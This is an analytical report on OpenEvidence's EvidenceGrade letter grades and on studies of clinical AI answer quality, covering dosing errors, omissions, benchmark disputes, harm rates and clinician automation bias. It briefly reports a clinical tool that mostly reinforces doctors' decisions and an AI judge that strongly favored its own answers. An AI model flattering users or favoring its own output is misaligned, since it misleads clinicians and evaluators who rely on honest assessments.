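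An answer can also report the trials correctly but apply them to the wrong patient. If the trials excluded people on dialysis, the usual dose may be too high for someone whose kidneys have failed. EvidenceGrade should lower the letter grade if it detects the mismatch, which offers some protection.

Omissions are harder to notice. An answer may give the right drug at the right dose but leave out a blood test that the patient needs first. Every sentence in that answer is true and well supported, and the letter grade can't reflect the evidence for advice the answer omits.

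In a paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*, Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported errors of this kind. They found that OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication and, when asked about managing a miscarriage, summarized research that didn't apply. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) calls the dose dangerously high.

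The dosing answer could still have earned an A from EvidenceGrade if it cited good trials of the drug. The miscarriage answer should have received a lower grade, because its research didn't fit the question. But the software had already treated that research as relevant when it wrote the answer, and it could make the same mistake when it scores the papers.

The Wisconsin team tested OpenEvidence before EvidenceGrade existed. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog, had already announced the team's paper on June 15. According to the post, earlier researchers had largely overlooked errors in how OpenEvidence summarizes its sources. Lotan and colleagues, for instance, checked whether the references existed, but not whether they supported the answers' claims. Individual examples like the Wisconsin team's show that such errors happen, but can't be used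 to estimate how often.

### Early studies of the answers

The main evaluations of OpenEvidence's answers all took place before EvidenceGrade launched in July 2026, so none of them examined the letter grades.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, the systematic review of 11 early studies, found interpretation errors in answers with accurate citations. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that guidelines cover, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. It also often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them. That is reassuring when the doctor is right, but a tool that mostly agrees with its users won't correct many of their mistakes. The reviewers considered the evidence thin for such a widely used tool because the studies were limited in scope or confined to narrow clinical areas.

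The six-country study by Benjamin and colleagues appeared in October 2026, but its searches predate EvidenceGrade's launch by about a year. In 80 evaluations of answers about 10 common conditions, the clinicians rated 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, and the rest contained at least minor inaccuracies. Only 73% got one of the top two ratings for comprehensiveness, and 75% for argument and evidence.

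The answer that left out malaria for a feverish child in Kenya shows why accuracy and completeness need separate ratings. Every illness it listed may have been a reasonable possibility, but a doctor who relied on the list could have missed malaria, which can be deadly.

Clinicians in the United States rated the management plans as closer to guidelines than clinicians elsewhere did. That comparison is based on 21 American ratings and 59 from other countries. The raters were also the study's authors, and they did not test a second tool for comparison, so the 88% suggests that most answers were good but does not give a precise error rate.

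### General models against specialized tools

On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an AI tool from the publisher of UpToDate, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Palmer, the general models beat both specialized tools on all three sets of questions:

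- 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a test of medical knowledge.
- 500 conversation-based questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI developed with physicians. AI models scored the answers.
- 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Three physicians, from a group of 12, scored each answer without knowing which tool had written it.

The physicians judged correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, as Spichak reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. On these 100 questions, OpenEvidence tied with Google's AI-generated search summaries.

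OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and apologize publicly. Its main scientific objection was contamination. The questions and answers in MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general model may have learned them in training. Nadler said OpenEvidence had chosen not to use them. The company also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the authors had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Oermann stood by the results and said the authors had disclosed their interests as the journal required.

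UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the division that owns it, told Palmer that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance", which would favor general models.

The contamination objection is strong for the public benchmarks, and the journal's reviewers had raised it. In response, the researchers added the 100 NYU questions, which had never been published, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, told Spichak they found this part of the study the most convincing. Ghassemi added that the physicians' ratings may still have favored general models because those models write more fluently.

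Three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 physicians saw two answers to a question in their own specialty and chose the better one, without knowing which tools had written them.

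OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. Each tool's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counted in neither. The table shows the results when physicians saw the answers without citations.

| Tool | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
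| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

Many of the differences were small. When the researchers counted only answers that physicians rated "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy figure fell to 9.6. The physicians took a median of about two minutes per comparison, which is hardly long enough to check the references. They couldn't see the citations, so the source quality column shows only how well supported the text seemed. OpenEvidence's source quality figure rose to 59.3 among physicians who could see the citations.

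OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed the survey. But none of the authors is affiliated with the company, and Feng analyzed the results without knowing which tool was which. The lead in accuracy was also similar among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, at 22.6.

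### Why the two studies disagree

Each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. Oermann told Palmer that NYU doctors tended to ask short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. Doctors may also save certain kinds of questions for certain tools.

This can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, where OpenEvidence had lost in the NYU study, and physicians again preferred OpenEvidence, with an accuracy figure of 14.1. The change of graders may not explain the different result either. AI models scored HealthBench at NYU and physicians did so here, but when Feng's team had three AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons on OpenEvidence users' questions, the models generally chose the same winner.

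How researchers accessed the tool may matter too. The NYU team entered every question by hand. Feng's team used an API, a direct connection between programs, partly because text copied from the website can lose its formatting or get cut off. The second study also used newer versions of GPT and Claude, but the same version of Gemini. OpenEvidence itself changes continually.

The two studies together don't establish which kind of tool is better. Feng's comparison also doesn't show how often any tool is wrong, because an answer with one dangerous error still beats an answer with two.

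### Severe errors in the NOHARM study

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford and Harvard, measured harm directly. It used 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. An updated version from July 13, 2026, includes OpenEvidence and three other clinical tools, from Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health.

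For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated each action on whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how serious a mistake would be. For a simple urinary infection, for example, it is appropriate to test the urine but not to prescribe opioids for the pain. Each tool wrote a plan for the patient, and an AI program matched the plan to the rated actions. A tool could therefore lose points for giving bad advice or for leaving out good advice.

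The table shows the percentage of cases in which following the plan could have caused severe harm. The ranges for the two kinds of tool come from Palmer.

| Plan | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Four clinical tools | 2.9% to 5.4% |
| General models | 8.9% to 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, so the results support clinical tools as a group but don't show that OpenEvidence is safer than its competitors.

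Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors across all the systems. This matters for EvidenceGrade because a plan can omit an essential test and still cite excellent trials for everything it recommends. Wu and colleagues warn that a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

The rates may be too high because the program often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it, and many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. On the other hand, an error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. The cases were also puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for the more than one million questions OpenEvidence receives each day.

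Most of the results came from APIs in May and June 2026, shortly before EvidenceGrade launched. The researchers also entered a subset of cases by hand in April and May. For every product tested both ways, the API result was better. The tests took place at different times, but doctors who use the website may get somewhat worse answers than the main figures suggest.

The researchers didn't evaluate citations and had no letter grades to examine, so their study can't show whether answers with strong evidence contained fewer severe errors.

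### What the company's release reported

NOHARM also included a trial in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. Physicians did better in both groups of cases where they could use AI, but they often left out good advice GPT-5.4 had given them.

In its July 20 release, OpenEvidence emphasized a different result. When physicians could use any resource, they chose OpenEvidence more often than all other external AI chatbots combined. This shows that the tool was popular, but physicians may choose a tool because it is familiar, free or quick, so their choice doesn't show that the resulting plans were safe. The trial also can't show how much OpenEvidence improved their plans, because it assigned physicians to GPT-5.4 but never to OpenEvidence.

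Doximity also promoted the study, pointing out that it had ranked above OpenEvidence, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Jonathan Chen, one of the study's senior authors, told Palmer that comparing companies was "just not the point."

### A perfect exam score

In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. The company announced three new production models at the same time, free to US clinicians. The perfect score came after EvidenceGrade's launch, but MedQA is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't test the letter grades.

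OpenEvidence had objected to MedQA and other benchmarks in June. In July, Nadler told Palmer that researchers who wanted API access shouldn't use multiple-choice benchmarks. If the company kept the public answers out of Darwin's training, as Nadler said it had done before, memorization didn't inflate the score. But the exam covers only part of what a clinician needs from the tool.

A multiple-choice exam lists the right answer among the options, so the model only has to choose one. It doesn't have to find papers, report their results faithfully or decide which follow-up tests to mention, and it can't lose points for leaving something out.

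*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found a large gap between knowing guidelines and using them. Ten language models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory cases. In those cases, they averaged 0.770 for identifying the important clinical information, 0.165 for matching the case to the right evidence, and 0.160 for making recommendations. The materials were in Chinese, and the test doesn't measure OpenEvidence's performance, but the results are a good reason not to treat a perfect exam score as proof of safe advice.

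### Scoring the answer itself

One alternative is to grade the answer as well as the evidence. Trip, a medical search service, developed such a system for its AskTrip tool and planned to release it in early May 2026 if testing went well. Each answer gets two scores, each from 1 to 3.

The Evidence Strength score resembles EvidenceGrade. It draws on GRADE and depends on the type of study and how consistent and direct the evidence is. It also uses Trip's existing quality scores, so a trial or review with poor methods counts for less. The Answer Quality score covers whether the answer addresses the question, uses the evidence faithfully and expresses the right amount of confidence.

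Trip gives the example of asking whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as regular petroleum jelly. The search found almost no direct evidence, and the closest article concerned a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so Evidence Strength was 1. But the answer explained the chemical difference correctly and acknowledged the lack of direct comparisons, so Answer Quality was 3. A single letter grade for the evidence would make this answer look poor, although a doctor could learn what they needed from it.

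The opposite combination is more dangerous. An answer that cites three excellent trials but gives ten times the right dose should score 3 for evidence and 1 for quality. The table shows how the two approaches should handle several common problems, based on their published descriptions.

| Problem | EvidenceGrade's letter | AskTrip's Answer Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| The studies are weak | Should be low | Low only if the answer sounds too certain |
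| The answer misstates a dose from a good trial | Can still be high | Should be low |
| The trials excluded patients like this one | Should fall if the software detects the mismatch | Should fall if the answer ignores the mismatch |
| The answer omits an essential test | Can still be high | Low only if the scorer knows that the test is needed |
| The search missed an important trial | Can still be high | Can still be high |

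An answer can also score well for faithfulness and still be wrong if its source is wrong. For example, it might repeat a dose that was misprinted in a paper.

Scoring answers automatically is itself difficult. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, AI judges mostly agreed with physicians on the best tool but ranked the others differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, average agreement with physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that three leading models did not consistently favor their own answers, but they disagreed with physicians and with one another even when using the same scoring criteria. On one set of diagnostic cases, the average score was 59% from GPT-5 and 74% from physicians.

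AI graders do much better when physicians have already listed the right actions. In NOHARM, an AI grader's agreement with physicians was 0.80, about the same as the physicians' agreement with each other. A doctor's new question doesn't come with such a list, so the grader has to work out what a complete answer would include, and it may miss the same medical test that the answer left out.

Averages can also hide the worst answers. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) compared OpenEvidence with a chatbot built by the study's own team, using 50 questions about long COVID. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the two tools' averages were almost equal, at 4.27 and 4.31 out of 5. But three of OpenEvidence's answers got the lowest possible score on at least one measure, and none of the other chatbot's did. The study did not assess OpenEvidence's letter grades, and GPT-4o, the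 only judge, may have been wrong about all three answers.

Doximity instead has specialist physicians review AI-generated answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and possible bias, through a system called PeerCheck that it announced in December 2025. A specialist can notice a wrong dose or a missing test that software overlooks. But the specialists review only some of the answers, and they can't check a new one while the doctor waits.

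Researchers could test whether answers with better EvidenceGrade letters are also more accurate. Feng's team published its 620 questions, so others could put them to OpenEvidence now, record the grades and have specialists check each answer against its sources for errors and omissions. If 8% of the answers graded C contained a serious error but only 1% of those graded A did, doctors could also use the grade as a warning that an answer might be wrong. If the rates were 5% and 4%, the grade would be of little use for that purpose. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 620 questions, because 4% of 200 answers is only eight.

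## How clinicians use and read the grade

A doctor who sees a letter grade next to an answer still has to decide whether to act on the answer or check the references first. Her decision depends on what she asked, how well she knows the subject and what she thinks the grade means.

### What clinicians ask

On October 15, 2026, *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. They analyzed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians asked between January 2024 and June 2026. Physicians made up 58.4% of the users and asked 63.5% of the questions, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Most of the other users were nurse practitioners, physician assistants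 and pharmacists.

Monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. The average number of questions per active user rose from 18.0 to 39.5 a month, according to Yesil (2026), in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*. These figures are hard to reconcile with the company's July claim that a majority of US physicians use the tool daily. A majority would be more than 500,000 physicians, or about 90% of the 556,200 who asked it anything in two and a half years.

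Younger doctors used OpenEvidence most. Physicians in their first ten years after graduation used it 2.54 times as much as expected from their share of the workforce, and doctors still in specialist training used it 1.84 times as much. The ratio was 2.00 for cancer and blood specialists and 0.24 for radiologists and orthopedic surgeons.

A language model sorted 38.8 million of the questions by purpose and topic. Of the physicians' questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, including 33.1% on treatment and management and 13.9% on diagnosis. Another 14.1% were requests for drug information. The share of questions outside the asker's own field ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians.

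The study measured use, so it can't show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Its data end in June 2026, just before EvidenceGrade launched, so they include no letter grades. Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, including Finlayson, who helped lead the work on EvidenceGrade. Jean Gabriel Jeannot reports in *OpenEvidence*, a French-language article for a Swiss site on medical AI, that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. These ties matter less for a count of questions than they would for a claim about accuracy, but outsiders would need the company's records to repeat the count.

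Rohan Khera, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo and Joseph Ross wrote an editorial that *JAMA* published alongside the study. According to Jeannot, they warn that a citation does not prove an answer right, because the answer may misinterpret the paper or apply it to a patient it doesn't fit. They also ask whether AI summaries help young doctors learn or let them skip the effort that develops clinical reasoning.

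### Where a grade could help most

Treatment questions suit EvidenceGrade well because GRADE's rules work best when studies compare one treatment with another. Treatment and drug questions together made up 47% of physicians' questions. Some drug questions have nothing to grade, but physicians still ask many questions that suit the feature.

Given how many of these questions OpenEvidence receives, researchers know too little about the quality of its answers. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of such tools cover diagnosis or exam questions. The NOHARM study, which scored whole management plans, is an important exception.

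A grade could probably help doctors most with questions outside their own field. Suppose an emergency physician sees a patient at night with severe diarrhea, which may be a side effect of a new cancer drug. An oncologist would know the main trials and might notice that one was missing from the references. The emergency physician has probably never read those trials, so a letter grade gives her information she doesn't have.

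A clinician can't easily tell whether the letter grade is right when the question falls outside her specialty. In Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), Azra Bihorac argues that this is where a consultation helps most and where a clinician is least able to recognize a wrong answer.

A clinician who doesn't know the field can still open the main trial and check whether its patients resembled her own, whether it used the dose given in the answer, and how many people took part. But she would need a specialist or a proper search to find out whether another trial had reached the opposite result.

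The 88% figure probably overstates the problem for emergency physicians. They treat heart attacks and strokes every week, but software that sorts questions by topic may file questions about them under cardiology and neurology, so these questions can count as outside the physicians' specialty.

### An A is not an instruction

EvidenceGrade rates the evidence behind an answer, so an A doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor should use the treatment. If five large trials show that a vitamin doesn't prevent heart attacks, an answer advising against it could earn an A. A doctor who remembers only the vitamin and the grade could mistake the A for a recommendation to use it.

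A D grade means that the support for a treatment comes from sources such as case reports or laboratory work, not that the treatment is harmful. A drug for a disease that affects 200 people worldwide may never have better evidence, and it may still be the patient's best option.

Doctors can understandably confuse evidence with advice because they already use a letter scale for advice. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that evaluates screening and other preventive care, uses the letters A, B, C, D and I. The table compares its scale with EvidenceGrade's. Net benefit means benefits minus harms.

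| Letter | EvidenceGrade | USPSTF |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strongest evidence | Recommends the service, with high certainty that the net benefit is substantial |
| B | Suitable studies with notable limitations | Recommends the service, with at least a moderate net benefit |
| C | Weaker studies or expert opinion | Advises offering it only to selected patients, because the net benefit is small |
| D | Case reports, laboratory research or reasoning from mechanisms | Advises against the service, because it has no net benefit or does more harm than good |
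| U or I | U: no grade | I: not enough evidence to weigh benefits against harms |

The USPSTF needs at least moderate certainty before it gives a D, so the evidence behind a D may be quite good. It gives screening for pancreatic cancer a D, as the librarian Pinotti notes in Mount Sinai's guide to evidence grades. If a doctor asks OpenEvidence whether to screen a healthy 60-year-old for this cancer, the answer could cite that recommendation, advise against screening and have an EvidenceGrade of A or B.

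The opposite mistake could deprive a patient of treatment. A family doctor who uses the USPSTF scale every day might see a D next to a drug for a rare disease and assume that a panel had advised against it. The D means that the evidence is weak, and the closest USPSTF equivalent is usually an I.

Other clinical references, such as UpToDate, use a number for the strength of a recommendation and a letter for the quality of its evidence, so a strong recommendation based on poor evidence is a 1C. The separate number makes it harder to mistake the letter for advice. But the letters stop at C, so a doctor used to this notation may think C is also the lowest grade on OpenEvidence's scale.

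### Would words work better than letters?

OpenEvidence could put a short sentence next to the letter, such as "Small studies; the real effect may be quite different." But Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evidence-informed language* that there is no generally accepted way to put the strength of evidence into words.

Two randomized trials suggest that plain words can help the general public recognize uncertainty. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, researchers showed adults in Norway and the United States the results of a study on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching covid-19. They then asked whether enough was known to be sure. Across both trials, people who read a plain statement of the uncertainty had about twice the odds of answering correctly as people who read none.

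The benefit came entirely from the American trial, where the odds were almost four times as high. In Norway, the plain wording made practically no difference. GRADE's standard wording gave an inconclusive result overall (odds ratio 1.34, confidence interval 0.79 to 2.28).

Clinicians know more about research than most of the participants did, so they might gain less from plain language. They also have less time to read it. But a sentence can show that the evidence is about pain relief and not safety, which a letter grade can't.

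### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

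Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The experiment used an unusually high error rate, so these percentages don't predict how often doctors would follow a wrong answer from OpenEvidence.

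Wrong AI advice also reduced clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Trainees and doctors working outside their field account for much of OpenEvidence's use.

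Other doctors trust AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists mostly kept their own opinion. They switched to the AI's answer only 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. A signal of when to trust the AI might have helped them.

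The dermatologists were judging skin problems, which they see every day, and had their own opinions to defend. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence about an unfamiliar disease may not have an opinion. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomized study closer to this situation. Internal medicine faculty adopted the recommendations in consultation advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed a human specialist or an AI had written them.

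### Experiments with certainty labels

The following experiments mostly tested labels that show how confident an AI is in its own output. None tested EvidenceGrade, which grades the research behind an answer. The results are still relevant because a busy doctor may treat both kinds of label as a sign of how much to trust an answer.

A low rating seems to make people more careful. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested confidence scores in an AI tool for breast cancer diagnosis. When the tool showed a low score, users trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer to make a diagnosis. High scores raised trust only slightly. If clinicians respond similarly to letter grades, a C or D could be more useful than an A, since it would prompt them to slow down.

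But a high rating can have a much larger effect. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, scoring the AI's responses reduced the share that clinicians overrode from 87.64% to 33.29%. Clinicians overrode 1.7% of predictions with 90% to 99% confidence.

The study presents this as a success, and it may well be one if clinicians had been rejecting good advice. But a system with accurate confidence scores should be wrong in 1% to 10% of those predictions. If more than 1.7% were wrong, clinicians must have accepted some errors.

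A certainty label can also affect how confident people feel. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.1 points. Explanations of the advice had no effect on confidence.

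The broader literature is mixed but fairly hopeful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust was well matched to the AI's competence. Certainty signals were among the factors that affected this match. In 3 of the 11, some clinicians still relied too much on the AI or favored advice that confirmed their own view, particularly when they were short of time or found its explanations very reassuring.

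### Whether doctors open the references

A letter grade could save doctors time by showing them which answers to check and, at the same time, persuade them to stop checking the others.

Suppose OpenEvidence gives 1,000 answers an A and 200 a D, and that 2% of the A answers (20) and 5% of the D answers (10) contain serious errors. For simplicity, assume that doctors catch every error in the answers whose references they check. Without grades, they check the references for half of all answers. With grades, they check them for only 20% of the A answers but 90% of the D answers.

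| | Answers checked | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without letters | 600 | 15 | 15 |
| With letters | 380 | 13 | 17 |

With the letters, doctors find more errors per check and make 220 fewer checks. But they miss 17 errors, two more than without the letters, and 16 of the 17 are in answers with an A. If doctors checked another 100 of the A answers, they would find about two more errors. They would then miss about as many errors as without the letters, with 120 fewer checks.

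Researchers have little evidence on which clinicians would do this. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool that lets users examine the reasons for its predictions. The nine senior clinicians in the study checked the AI's work significantly more than the seven junior clinicians did. The clinicians were more confident with the tool than without it, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate.

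*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI agent, which showed how it used outside tools, with a model that only reasoned in text. The visible steps made physicians more willing to accept good advice but did much less to help them reject bad advice. Physicians wrongly distrusted correct output 4.6% of the time with the agent and 52.9% with the text-only model. They trusted incorrect output 23.9% of the time with the agent and 27.4% with the text-only model.

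Checking also matters for regulation. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA applies this test in its guidance on such software. OpenEvidence's references help clinicians do this, but clinicians can't easily review a letter grade without knowing how the trained model weighed the papers.

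### A trial of the letters

Researchers could test EvidenceGrade by giving clinicians the same answers in three versions: without a letter, with the letter that is correct according to trained GRADE raters, and with a letter two levels too high. Some answers should misreport a dose or leave out an essential test. The researchers would record what each clinician decided and which references they opened. Half the questions should come from outside the clinician's own field.

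If the correct letter grades improved decisions without making clinicians check the faulty answers less, OpenEvidence would have good evidence that the feature helps. The version with inflated grades would show how much harm a grading error could do.

The company could also use its own records to compare how often clinicians opened references before and after July 2026. It would have to allow for other changes to the product, and a click doesn't show that anyone read the paper. But if clicks on references fell sharply for answers graded A and not for those graded D, that would suggest clinicians were using the grade instead of the references.
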